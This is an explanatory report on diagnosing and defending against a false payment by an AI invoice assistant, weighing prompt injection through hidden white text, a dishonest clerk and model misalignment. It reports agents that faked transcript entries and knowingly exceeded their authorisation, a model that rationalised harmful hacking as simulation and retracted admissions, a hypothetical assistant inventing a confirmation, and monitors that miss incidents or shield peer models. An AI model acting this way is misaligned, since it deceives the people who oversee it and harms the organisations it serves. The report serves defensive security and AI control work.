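All these tests depend on accurate records. METR found that some agents in the Hugging Face incident had worked out how to run one command while their transcript showed another. The faked entries METR saw were small, but an investigator who replayed such a transcript would be testing events that never happened.

The company therefore needs some records that the assistant can read but not edit, and preferably some that another organisation keeps. If the assistant's notes record a telephone confirmation from the cleaning firm, the phone company's call log can show whether a call took place. The email provider can supply the original message, and the bank can confirm when the payment request arrived. The company has to arrange for most of these records before an incident, because it can't recover records that nobody kept.

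### Why the assistant's explanation is weak evidence

The quickest way to investigate would be to ask the assistant why it paid. It might answer that the company had confirmed the work. A manipulated assistant could say this because it believed the white text, while a misaligned one could have invented the confirmation. The investigator can check the claim, but the answer doesn't show which of the two roles the assistant played.

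Anthropic's first diagnosis of the hacking incidents relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident by itself to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, but what it had already read and done seems to have biased it.

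The model's answers to follow-up questions were also unreliable. It admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary follow-ups, but in 27 per cent when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that its operators would not read. When it conceded a small chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56 per cent of cases and insisted that everything was simulated.

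This doesn't show that the model was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that it was aware of misleading anyone, and a person who has committed to a plan can also explain away bad news without lying. But even a sincere explanation can be wrong about the cause. Vaid makes a similar point about agents that cited acceptance as their reason for cheating, and gives more weight to the experiments that changed only the label on the cheat than to those stated reasons.

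Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is fair when the alternatives are new and sensitive to small choices in how researchers run them. Anthropic also admits that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The invoice company should read the assistant's explanation for leads, then look for evidence that would exist only if the explanation were true.

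The explanation can also mislead an automated investigator. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. If the company has another copy of its assistant write the incident report, that copy may accept the invented phone call as real for a similar reason.

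### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

If the company blames hidden white text for a payment that was caused by the model's misalignment, it will filter its email and keep the model. The next unmatched invoice may contain no hidden text, and the assistant may pay it anyway. The AI developer, which is probably the only party able to retrain the model, might never hear about the problem. The payments could also stop for a while because no unmatched invoices arrived, and the company would wrongly credit the filter.

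The opposite error is also harmful. If a supplier's hidden text caused the payment and the company replaces the model, the new one will read the same inbox. It may resist the text better, but the supplier can try different wording. If the clerk committed the fraud and the company blames the assistant, a dishonest employee keeps access to the accounts. The company could also fire an innocent clerk if it mistakes a stolen session for the clerk's own work.

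An incident with several causes needs several repairs, and correctly diagnosing one cause can distract from the others. Cline removed the vulnerable agent within hours of Khan's publication, which closed the likely entry route, but the stolen credential still worked, so the attacker no longer needed the agent. Anthropic improved the isolation of its tests after its own incidents, which it believes isolation would have prevented. But if it had kept to its first diagnosis, it would have had less reason to look for the biased reasoning and recklessness it later found in the models.

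Anthropic's investigation did not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, even with access to the model's training and internal activity. A company that only rents a model has far less evidence. It may have to record the payment in its incident report as "probably manipulation, misalignment not ruled out", and its repairs should cover both until it has better evidence.

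## Which defences work against all three roles, and which trade one risk for another?

A company that can't tell whether manipulation or misalignment caused its assistant to make a payment needs defences that work in both cases. Limits outside the model, such as a spending cap, come closest to working against all three roles, because they apply to every payment request, whatever caused it. Other defences cover only one or two roles, and some reduce one risk by increasing another.

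This is how seven defences would do against the three versions of the cleaning firm's invoice:

| Defence | Victim: the supplier hides text | Tool: the clerk gives a dishonest order | Adversary: the assistant prefers a short queue | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on permissions and spending | Cap the loss | Cap the loss | Cap the loss, if the assistant can't change the limits | Some genuine payments wait |
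| A delay before money leaves | Helps if someone checks | Helps if someone other than the clerk checks | Helps if the check doesn't rely on the assistant's notes | Suppliers get their money later |
| Keeping outside text away from the assistant | Strong | No effect | No effect | The assistant can do less |
| Training the model to rank instructions | Reduces the risk | Helps if the order breaks a company rule | Little effect | Results vary between models |
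| Separating the plan from outside text | Strong | Only through added payment rules | Only through added payment rules | More engineering, more blocked payments |
| Refusing requests that look harmful | Little effect | Helps if the fraud is obvious | Little effect | Honest users get refusals too |
| Approval by a person | Helps if the person sees the original invoice | Helps if someone other than the clerk approves | Helps if the person sees records the assistant can't edit | Time and fatigue |

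### Limits that apply whatever the cause

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. The invoice assistant needs to read supplier records, look up orders and request payments. It doesn't need to edit the records, change the fixed rule or search old email, where it might find a manager's password. Removing those permissions barely affects the company's work and closes routes that a supplier, an intruder or the assistant itself could use. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, notes that the same prompt injection may do little harm in a tightly restricted agent but leak data from one with broad access to files and passwords.

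*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) recommends adjusting an agent's permissions to each task. For example, the company could switch off the payment tool while the assistant answers a supplier's question about a payment date. The paper's design also puts a "policy engine" between an agent and its tools. This is ordinary software that checks each action against fixed rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. In the paper's example, the engine blocks purchases over $500 and asks the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. The engine doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so it still works when that reasoning goes wrong.

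The invoice company could lose 350,000 euros between its Friday checks because its fixed rule doesn't limit the number of payments. Suppose its genuine invoices usually total 60,000 euros a week. A weekly cap of 80,000 euros would reduce the worst case by more than three-quarters for all three roles, although in a busy week some suppliers would have to wait until somebody raised the cap. A cap on the total paid against each invoice would also stop the clerk from splitting an 8,000-euro invoice in two.

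Isolation restricts which other systems the assistant can reach. If its only link to the ordering system is read-only, it can't use a stolen password to create an order there. But isolation doesn't protect the connections that remain. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the assistant send data out in a plausible message. A sandbox can also have unknown flaws, as OpenAI's did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that isolation takes work to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability.

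Making the assistant's actions reversible gives the company time to undo harmful ones that the limits let through. The payment system could hold each payment for two working days and send the accounts manager a list. The delay helps only if somebody reads the list, and that person shouldn't be the clerk who ordered the payment. Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending a supplier's bank details to a stranger.

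One false invoice for 4,800 euros could still pass all these limits if nobody noticed it during the delay. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules often lack context and so may allow a harmful action or block a legitimate one. The company can give its rule more context by requiring a matching order and confirmation of the work, both from systems that the assistant can't change. If the clerk can create orders, someone else has to confirm the work.

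Every payment passes through the same rule, so a mistake in it would help suppliers, clerks and a misaligned assistant. The company should test that rule especially carefully.

### Breaking up a dangerous combination

Some defences specifically target manipulation. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one assistant all three of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can then use an instruction in the untrusted content to have the assistant fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

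The invoice assistant has all three. It can read suppliers' bank details, it reads strangers' emails, and it can write to outsiders in emails and in payment reference fields. The company could remove most of this outside communication by having ordinary code fill in the payment reference and limiting the assistant's emails to a few standard replies. Willison says vendors usually fixed such flaws by closing the route through which data left. He is suspicious of products that promise to detect injections. They often advertise that they catch 95 per cent of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

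The lethal trifecta concerns stolen data, though, and the cleaning firm only wanted to be paid. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
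- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

Meta suggests that an assistant that manages someone's inbox could read only messages from trusted senders. That would not help the invoice company, because the cleaning firm is a listed supplier and would count as trusted. The company can't remove access to the payment system either, since the assistant exists to pay invoices. It could have the assistant prepare payments for a person to confirm, or divide the job between two sessions. One session would read the invoice but have no payment tool. The other would make the payment and receive only a supplier number, an order number and an amount. The sessions must not share free-text notes, or the white text could travel from one to the other.

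### Why removing outside text is not enough

Suppose the company goes further and stops accepting invoices by email. Suppliers now fill in a web form with three fields: supplier number, order number and amount. The assistant never sees a word that an outsider wrote. The three versions of the fraud then go like this:

1. The cleaning firm has nowhere to hide an instruction. It can still claim money for work it never did, but it can no longer tell the assistant to skip the check for a matching order.
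2. The clerk opens the assistant, writes that the cleaning firm's work has been confirmed, and orders the payment. This message comes through the staff channel, which the form didn't change, so the assistant pays as before.
3. The misaligned assistant receives an invoice with no matching order. The form has not changed its preference for a short queue, so it invents a telephone confirmation and pays.

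The form removed something that only the supplier's trick needed. The clerk's fraud depends on the right to give orders, and the misaligned assistant's fraud depends on its own preference and its access to the payment system.

One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that works on a company's internal systems and can access and change live systems. The agent satisfies the Rule of Two because the company filters out untrustworthy data, and developers minimise human involvement so that it can work at scale. This design is reasonable against prompt injection, but a misaligned agent, or one directed by a dishonest employee, would have broad powers and little human oversight. Meta states that the rule is not sufficient against other threats, including agents' mistakes and excessive privileges, and that it doesn't replace least privilege.

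### Ranking instructions

An instruction hierarchy is an order of priority that a developer trains a model to follow when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, then tool. System messages can contain OpenAI's safety policies, developer messages come from whoever built the product, and tool outputs include documents and web pages. For the invoice assistant, the accounts department's rules would go in the developer message, the clerk would be the user, and an invoice would arrive as tool output.

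Ignoring every instruction in an invoice would be simpler but less useful. The assistant should normally follow an instruction such as "Please quote reference 2217 when paying", even though it comes from an outsider. Willison notes in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that OpenAI researchers made this point when they proposed the hierarchy in 2024. They wanted models to judge whether a lower-level instruction fits or conflicts with the higher-level ones.

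To train this behaviour, OpenAI gave a model simple conflicts between instructions, which a short program could mark. A higher-priority message might limit the model to answering "yes" or "no", while a lower-priority one was written to get a different answer. The trained version of GPT-5 Mini followed the developer over the user in 95 per cent of OpenAI's internal tests, up from 83 per cent. It also resisted prompt injection better and refused more unsafe requests from users when its system message included a safety policy. Its refusals of harmless requests did not increase, but its win rate in chat against an older model fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

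This makes instruction ranking one of the few training methods with evidence of benefits in two roles. If the company's rules forbid paying without an order, a well-trained assistant should refuse to do so whether the instruction comes from the white text or the clerk. The benefit is smaller if the clerk lies, because a claim like "The order exists, but the system is down" doesn't conflict with the company's rule.

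Models vary greatly in how reliably they follow the higher-priority instruction. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios, most of which contained conflicting instructions, and found overall compliance rates from 32.9 to 97.8 per cent. On average, models put the system's instructions above the user's in 84.6 per cent of cases, but put the user's above those in tool outputs in only 69.6 per cent. A model that resists a user's attempts to override the system may therefore still follow instructions in a tool output that conflict with the user's.

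McCauley and colleagues also found that several models resisted instructions to take unauthorised actions more reliably than instructions to change the language or facts of an answer. A supplier could exploit this by getting the assistant to report falsely that a matching order exists, instead of telling it to pay. If a later step relies on that report, it leads to the same payment.

Adding more warnings to the prompt doesn't always help. It improved compliance for some of the models in McCauley and colleagues' study but not others. *IH-Challenge* (2026), the paper on OpenAI's training method, reports that most of the additional protections tested worked on the original GPT-5 Mini but did less for the trained version, and sometimes made it less robust.

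An instruction hierarchy does little about misalignment, because it sets which instruction has priority but doesn't ensure that the model follows it. In the Hugging Face attack, agents wrote that they were going beyond what the user had authorised, then carried on.

### Separating the plan from the data

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that divides the work between two models. The planning model sees the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes a plan as a short program. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or a number. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks those records against the company's rules, so CaMeL doesn't rely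 on a model to recognise a bad instruction.

Suppose the clerk honestly asks for this week's invoices to be paid. The planning model writes a program that takes the order number from each invoice, looks up the order, and pays if the order is genuine and unpaid. The quarantined model then reads the cleaning firm's invoice, including the white text. The text may make it return a false order number, but the text can't remove the lookup, which is already in the program. The lookup finds no such order, so the program doesn't pay.

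Injected text can still change the values in a plan, so CaMeL also tracks where those values come from. An example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. If the invoice company adopted this rule and took the amounts from the invoices, the rule would block every payment. The company would have to take the amount from the order and the account number from the supplier records. A person would then have to handle any invoice that legitimately differs from its order, perhaps because the cleaners worked an extra hour.

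*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that use tools, while completing a comparable share of ordinary tasks. This is better evidence than a model's refusal of known attacks, because the protection comes from the system's structure and doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. The protection does depend on the system's rules, however. If the cleaning firm quoted the number of a genuine order for work it hadn't finished, the company would still pay unless a rule also required confirmation of the work.

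Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. A company can, for instance, require confirmation before every payment. If some path through the plan breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the planning model tries to repair the plan. The method can reject safe plans because it simplifies loops and so checks sequences of steps that would never occur.

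CaMeLoT and CaMeL both trust the user's request, so neither treats the clerk as a threat. They also assume that the danger comes from outside the planning model. In CaMeLoT, a value that the planner writes directly into the program counts as trusted. A misaligned planner could write in "4,800 euros" and the cleaning firm's account number, and the rule on untrusted amounts would not block the payment. The rule requiring a confirmation would still block it, as long as the planner couldn't produce the confirmation itself. Rules about where data came from therefore protect mainly against manipulation, while rules about what must be true before a payment can protect against all three roles.

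### Does more obedience mean more misuse?

An instruction hierarchy makes an assistant more faithful to the people entitled to instruct it, which is a problem if one of them is dishonest. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many methods for aligning AI involve a similar trade-off. Their paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that is better than people at practically all intellectual work, but they think a milder version might apply to current systems.

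Making an AGI more faithful to its operators seems to reduce the danger of a takeover by the AI while increasing the danger of one by people. An AGI whose goals differ from its designers' might take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. An AGI that reliably does what its operators want wouldn't do this on its own account, but it would give those operators the means to dominate everyone else. Would-be dictators could hardly carry out a long plan with a system that kept pursuing other aims.

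Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two objections to the claim that a misaligned AGI would seek power. The first is that extreme power may be no more useful than moderate power, and that seizing it has drawbacks. They reply that more power would keep helping with a goal that has no limit in time or scope, and that a takeover might have few drawbacks for a vastly superior system. The second is that an AGI might act on a collection of learned habits instead of pursuing one consistent goal. They reply that it could probably still plan, and that habits which training selected for usefulness could include gaining power. They concede that some misaligned systems might be less dangerous for these reasons.

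They also question the claim that an aligned AGI is dangerous by definition because it does whatever its operators want. Whether it is dangerous depends on whom it is aligned with. If it gave weight to the interests of everyone it could harm, serving its target faithfully would not mean harming anyone outside that group. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to reliably help someone else seize it. They conclude that there is no logical dilemma, and that whether a trade-off exists in practice depends on the technique.

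They think several current techniques probably increase misuse. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers makes the model more helpful, but someone who can train it further can use the same method to remove its refusals or give it harmful aims. Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but reversing the adjustment makes it less honest. This requires access to the inside of the model, so the risk comes mainly from its designers or from anyone who has stolen it.

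Corrigibility, meaning that people can correct a system and change its goals, has a similar drawback, because the wrong people may change them. A system that holds on to its goals is harder to misuse, but also harder to correct if those goals are wrong. Suppose the invoice assistant refuses any payment it judges suspicious. It may stop the clerk, but if it wrongly decides that the cleaning firm is a fraud, it may keep rejecting the firm's genuine invoices after a manager has checked them and told it to pay.

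Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider robustness research more promising. It aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under hostile input, which makes jailbreaks harder without giving anyone finer control over the model's goals. They also favour AI control and social measures such as independent risk assessments and clearer liability, which should rarely reduce one danger by increasing the other. They describe their conclusions as speculative and based on only a few techniques.

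Their question about whom the AI serves is also the most useful one for an ordinary company. The invoice assistant pays the false invoice if it faithfully serves the clerk, but refuses if it faithfully serves the company. OpenAI's results support this, since the same training made its model better at following the developer and at refusing unsafe requests from users. There is still a trade-off, because the company now depends on whoever writes its rules. An assistant that obeys those rules perfectly would help a dishonest finance director, or an intruder who gained access to the developer message.

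The argument that misalignment makes misuse difficult is weaker for an ordinary assistant than for a system that must carry out someone's long plan. An assistant whose only goal is a short queue would help the clerk, because paying the false invoice shortens the queue. The company therefore can't assume that an assistant that is hard to control is also hard to exploit.

### When safeguards block the defenders

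Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block them. These safeguards would stop a clerk who openly asked for help stealing 4,800 euros, but probably not one who falsely wrote that the cleaning firm's work had been confirmed. They also do little against white text that reads like a routine message, or against an assistant that acts without a harmful request. And they can block people who have a good reason to handle dangerous material.

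In July 2026, after a break-in at Hugging Face, the company's security team wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading models through commercial services. The requests included real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reported that the team had tried a model from a leading US company.

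The team then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers. They used it to do in hours what would usually take days. Running it locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own systems before an incident.

Hugging Face did not know at the time whose model had attacked it. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's and had run without such filters, so the safeguards hindered the defenders without restraining the attacker.

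This is one company's account, and it doesn't include how many requests the safeguards blocked or how much time the team lost. Hugging Face itself says the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Without safeguards, real attackers could use the same services. But the problem is hard to solve by reading requests more carefully, because a defender and an attacker can submit the same code. They differ in who they are and which systems they are allowed to access. Providers could check this in advance and give known security teams wider access, although an intruder who stole a team's login would then get that access too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly suggest using information about who is using a system, and how, to prevent misuse.

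### Approval by a person

Asking a person to approve each risky action appears to cover all three roles, because a manager could notice that nobody ordered the cleaning, whether the supplier, the clerk or the assistant was behind the payment. In practice, people approve most requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because the approved requests may all have been harmless.

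Tests that include actions people ought to reject are more revealing. In Anthropic's comparison, as Hyrax reports it, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or about 14 per cent. They blocked roughly 17 per cent early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since testers missed about five in six even early in a session.

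Another reason is that many prompts don't give people enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

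People do better in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided case by case approved 40 per cent (96 of 238) of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case, although only 16 people wrote rules.

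An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's classifier, which sorts commands into safe and dangerous, caught 89 per cent of the dangerous ones in the same comparison. That is far more than the testers caught, but the classifier still missed about one in nine, and a reviewer that is a copy of the assistant may share its weaknesses. The company could use an automatic reviewer for routine payments and save people's attention for the few that need it.

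Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, compared with about 3 per cent of individual prompts. It attributes this to people reading plans but clicking through prompts. Plans may also contain more to disagree with, but the difference is still a good reason to ask people fewer and larger questions. Instead of approving 70 payments one at a time, the accounts manager could review one weekly list with exceptions, such as missing orders and changed bank details, at the top. The payment system would then have to reject any payment not on the approved list.

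The manager's approval screen should take its facts from the original invoice and the ordering system, because the assistant's summary might repeat the white text or an invented phone call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a screen that links each request to earlier actions and their combined consequence. For the clerk's second payment of 4,000 euros, such a screen would show that the payment would bring the total for the invoice to 8,000.

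The manager who approves the order also needs to be someone other than the clerk who gave it, or the clerk could approve their own fraud. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals which people click through can create an "illusion of oversight". If the clerk approved the order, the record would show a human check even though the clerk was the only human involved.

Refusing one request may not stop the assistant either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that agents are designed to look for another way to do a task when someone denies them permission. If the manager rejects the cleaning firm's invoice, the assistant might resubmit it as two smaller payments or under a different order. The payment system should therefore block the invoice itself until a person releases it.

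## How should security teams and AI control researchers combine the three roles?

A spending cap works the same way whether a supplier, a clerk or the assistant is behind a payment. The company still has to decide whom to plan against, who should do the planning, and how much effort to put into guarding against an assistant that may never misbehave. Some specialists would treat the assistant as a possible insider threat, meaning someone who could use authorised access to harm an organisation, on purpose or not. Others think the cause of the harm matters less than the assistant's access. A third approach divides the problem and leaves attackers' own use of AI agents to other teams.

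### The assistant as an insider

Google DeepMind plans for its internal agents as it would for a possible rogue employee. Shah and Flynn compare this to a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the student but can still brake. An agent gets more permissions as its behaviour proves reliable. Granting permissions this way works better against mistakes than against misalignment, because an agent that behaved well only to gain access would build up the same good record as an aligned one.

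In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), wants companies to treat all advanced models as insider risks, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. According to The Queenslander's *Aussie firms cautioned on artificial intelligence* (2026), he repeated the advice at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney in November and told companies to be ambitious but cautious. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, reports that he also called for every agent to have its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does.

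*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about models on classified US government networks, calls the risk from such a model "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk a human insider poses. Most US insider-threat rules define an insider as a person, so programmes built on those rules may not cover a model with the same access.

Many large companies have already widened their definition of insider risk to include AI agents. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 78 per cent of the 600 heads of security surveyed by the security company Trellix included AI agents and other machine identities.

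### Authority instead of cause

In *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, similarly warns that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

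One of the Directorate's scenarios resembles the invoice assistant. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under the agent's own identity.

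The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so a company that followed this guidance strictly would probably not have built the invoice assistant.

Authority is easier to assess than motive because the company can look most of it up. But "inherit" is too narrow a word, because agents can also use access that nobody granted them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used credentials they had found in a public dataset, and those would not have been on a list of the permissions OpenAI had granted them. A list of permissions is also a poor guide to where trouble will start. It would show that the assistant can pay the cleaning firm 4,800 euros, but not that the firm is crooked or that the assistant has an impossible deadline.

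### Leaving attackers' agents to another team

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief on agent security focuses on agents deployed for a benign purpose. It covers attacks on those agents and accidental harm from agents that act against their users' intent, but treats criminals' use of agents for cyberattacks as a separate risk.

This makes sense as a division of labour, because a company can limit its own assistant's permissions but can't control how a criminal sets up an agent. The best defence against the Russian-speaking hackers' automated system was to install updates quickly, and the staff who do that may never work with the invoice assistant.

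The dishonest clerk fits awkwardly on either side of the boundary, because the clerk isn't attacking the assistant, the harm is deliberate, and there is no cyberattack. An ordinary insider-threat programme would cover the clerk if it checked the orders staff give to assistants as well as what staff do themselves.

The three approaches recommend many of the same things. Nadella calls models insiders, but his main demand is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", and the Frontier Model Forum also advises limiting what agents can reach. The invoice company can base its limits on permissions and use the insider assumption to search for threats. The Forum's boundary can help decide which team handles attacks by other people's agents, as long as somebody is responsible for the clerk.

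### How far the insider analogy goes

The definition in CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". It therefore fits an assistant in both the victim role and the adversary role. CISA also divides insider threats into types, which apply to the invoice company like this:

| Type of threat | When a person does it | At the invoice company |
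|---|---|---|
| Accidental | An employee opens an infected attachment | The assistant follows white text in an invoice (victim role) |
| Negligent | An employee knows a rule and ignores it | The assistant knows that it needs an order and pays without one to shorten its queue (adversary role) |
| Malicious | An employee steals for gain or out of resentment | The clerk steals through the assistant (tool role) |
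| Collusive | An employee works with an outside criminal | The clerk and the supplier split the money (also the tool role) |

The negligent type matters most for misalignment. CISA classes negligence as unintentional, even though negligent insiders choose to ignore rules they know. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were closer to negligent than malicious, because many knew the attack was out of scope but showed no hostility to their target. A company that looked only for malicious insiders would miss them. In the last two rows, the insider is the clerk, so the company's existing staff controls still apply.

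CISA defines an insider as a person, so strictly speaking the assistant can't be one. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the agency revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, but the new material on AI covers people who use AI to manipulate employees, not agents with their own access.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) examines how much of personnel security still works when the insider is an "entity" rather than a "person". Martin used to run the British government's protective security agency, and Mercer studies AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They classify human insiders partly by how deliberate the harm is and how far an outsider directs it. A tricked assistant does largely unintended harm under an outsider's direction, while a misaligned one does deliberate harm with little outside direction.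 They consider insiders recruited by a capable outsider the most dangerous. The closest AI equivalent is a model that somebody has poisoned in training so that a trigger will activate it later.

Most known human insiders turn against their employer after joining, so hiring checks miss them. An assistant can also change after a company installs it, for instance when the developer updates the model or well-meaning staff keep editing its instructions. Martin and Mercer add that an AI might persuade a manager to extend its access by claiming that it can't do its job otherwise.

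#### Motives and vetting

The analogy is weaker where personnel security depends on what people want. An article on Lawfare, a website about national security law, points out that AI models do not betray anyone for money, ideology, coercion or ego. Fear of losing a job or going to prison might deter a clerk from fraud, but the company has no reason to expect it to deter the assistant. Martin and Mercer's equivalent of deterrence is instead aimed at outsiders, by convincing them that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider would fail and become public.

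Employee vetting partly carries over to AI models. A model has no criminal record or debts to check, but its developer's documentation can serve as a rough CV, and a company can test a model far more thoroughly than it can test a job applicant.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes, however, that no evaluation before deployment can detect what it calls an agentic insider threat. This is true only because the survey defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly under evaluation. Real models are less consistent, and the UK government's hacking test exposed Mythos 5's misbehaviour.

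#### Twenty clerks and twenty copies

The most important difference is that employees are separate people. Suppose the company has 20 clerks, two of whom are dishonest. If one of those two needs a second signature from a randomly chosen colleague, the chance that the colleague is the other dishonest clerk is 1 in 19, or about 5 per cent. If the company instead runs 20 copies of one model, a fault in one may be present in all. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* puts this first among the differences between human spies and AI systems that secretly work against their developer.

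It also affects what happens after the company discovers a problem. If the company dismisses a dishonest clerk, the other 19 can carry on, but withdrawing a faulty model removes the assistant and the reviewing copy at once, so the company needs staff who can still process invoices by hand. However, investigators can put a model back in the same situation 50 times and watch what it does, which they can't do with a clerk.

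Pistillo and colleagues are therefore right that the harm can look the same, but the remedies have to differ. The US government assesses its staff against a set of guidelines and keeps vetting them, whereas Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the circumstances of their actual work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls in case both the tests and the monitoring fail.

### Does assuming the worst waste effort?

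One objection is that companies will mostly deal with mistakes. Shah and Flynn found that most events their monitor flagged were misunderstandings or overeagerness. Pogorelec reports that companies in the Trellix survey attributed, on average, 43 per cent of insider incidents to careless or accidental acts by people, 29 per cent to deliberate abuse by people and 28 per cent to AI or other autonomous systems. A company might conclude that it would do better to spend its money on training staff and writing clearer instructions.

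But many safeguards against a hostile assistant also limit mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. The user had not approved this, and nothing suggests anyone meant harm. If the booking system had enforced its own rules on every change, it would have blocked these actions whether they came from a confused assistant, a misaligned one or a cheating customer.

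The number of flagged events is also a poor guide to their cost. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 flagged events at the invoice company are mistakes that cost 50 euros each to correct, or about 50,000 euros in total. If the remaining event is caused by a hostile assistant that operates unchecked for a week with no cap on its total payments, it could cost 350,000 euros.

A monitor can flag only what it detects, so an agent that concealed its actions well would not be among the 1,000. Martin and Mercer point out that organisations underestimate human insiders for the same reason. A low count is therefore weak evidence that there are no hidden cases, though this doesn't show that there are any.

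The objection is stronger against safeguards that help only if an assistant is hiding something, such as searching a model's internal activity for signs of deception. These are expensive and require rare skills, and Google DeepMind itself believes that truly dangerous autonomous agents do not exist yet, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*. Shah and Flynn adjust the response to the possible harm, accepting delayed review of low-risk, reversible actions and keeping real-time blocking for the most dangerous ones. The invoice company should pay for spending limits and reliable records, but it has little reason to hire an interpretability team when its weekly payments are capped at 80,000 euros.

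### What each field brings

AI control researchers plan for a model being misaligned, as the company did when it worked out that it could lose 350,000 euros in a week. They also look for ways to get useful work from such a model.

Security teams bring tools that the invoice company would otherwise have to invent, such as separate logins, second signatures and incident response plans. They also know how people behave around these controls. For example, people may share a password when the approval process is slow.

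Control researchers are more likely than security teams to doubt a component that everyone else relies on, including the monitor. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that if a monitoring model won't report failures because it is protecting its peer, "the entire oversight architecture breaks". A security team that buys a monitoring tool will probably test whether it detects an outsider's attack, but may not think to test whether it reports misbehaviour by a copy of itself. Nadella's related worry is that a company using models to watch other models may end up with "nested black boxes".

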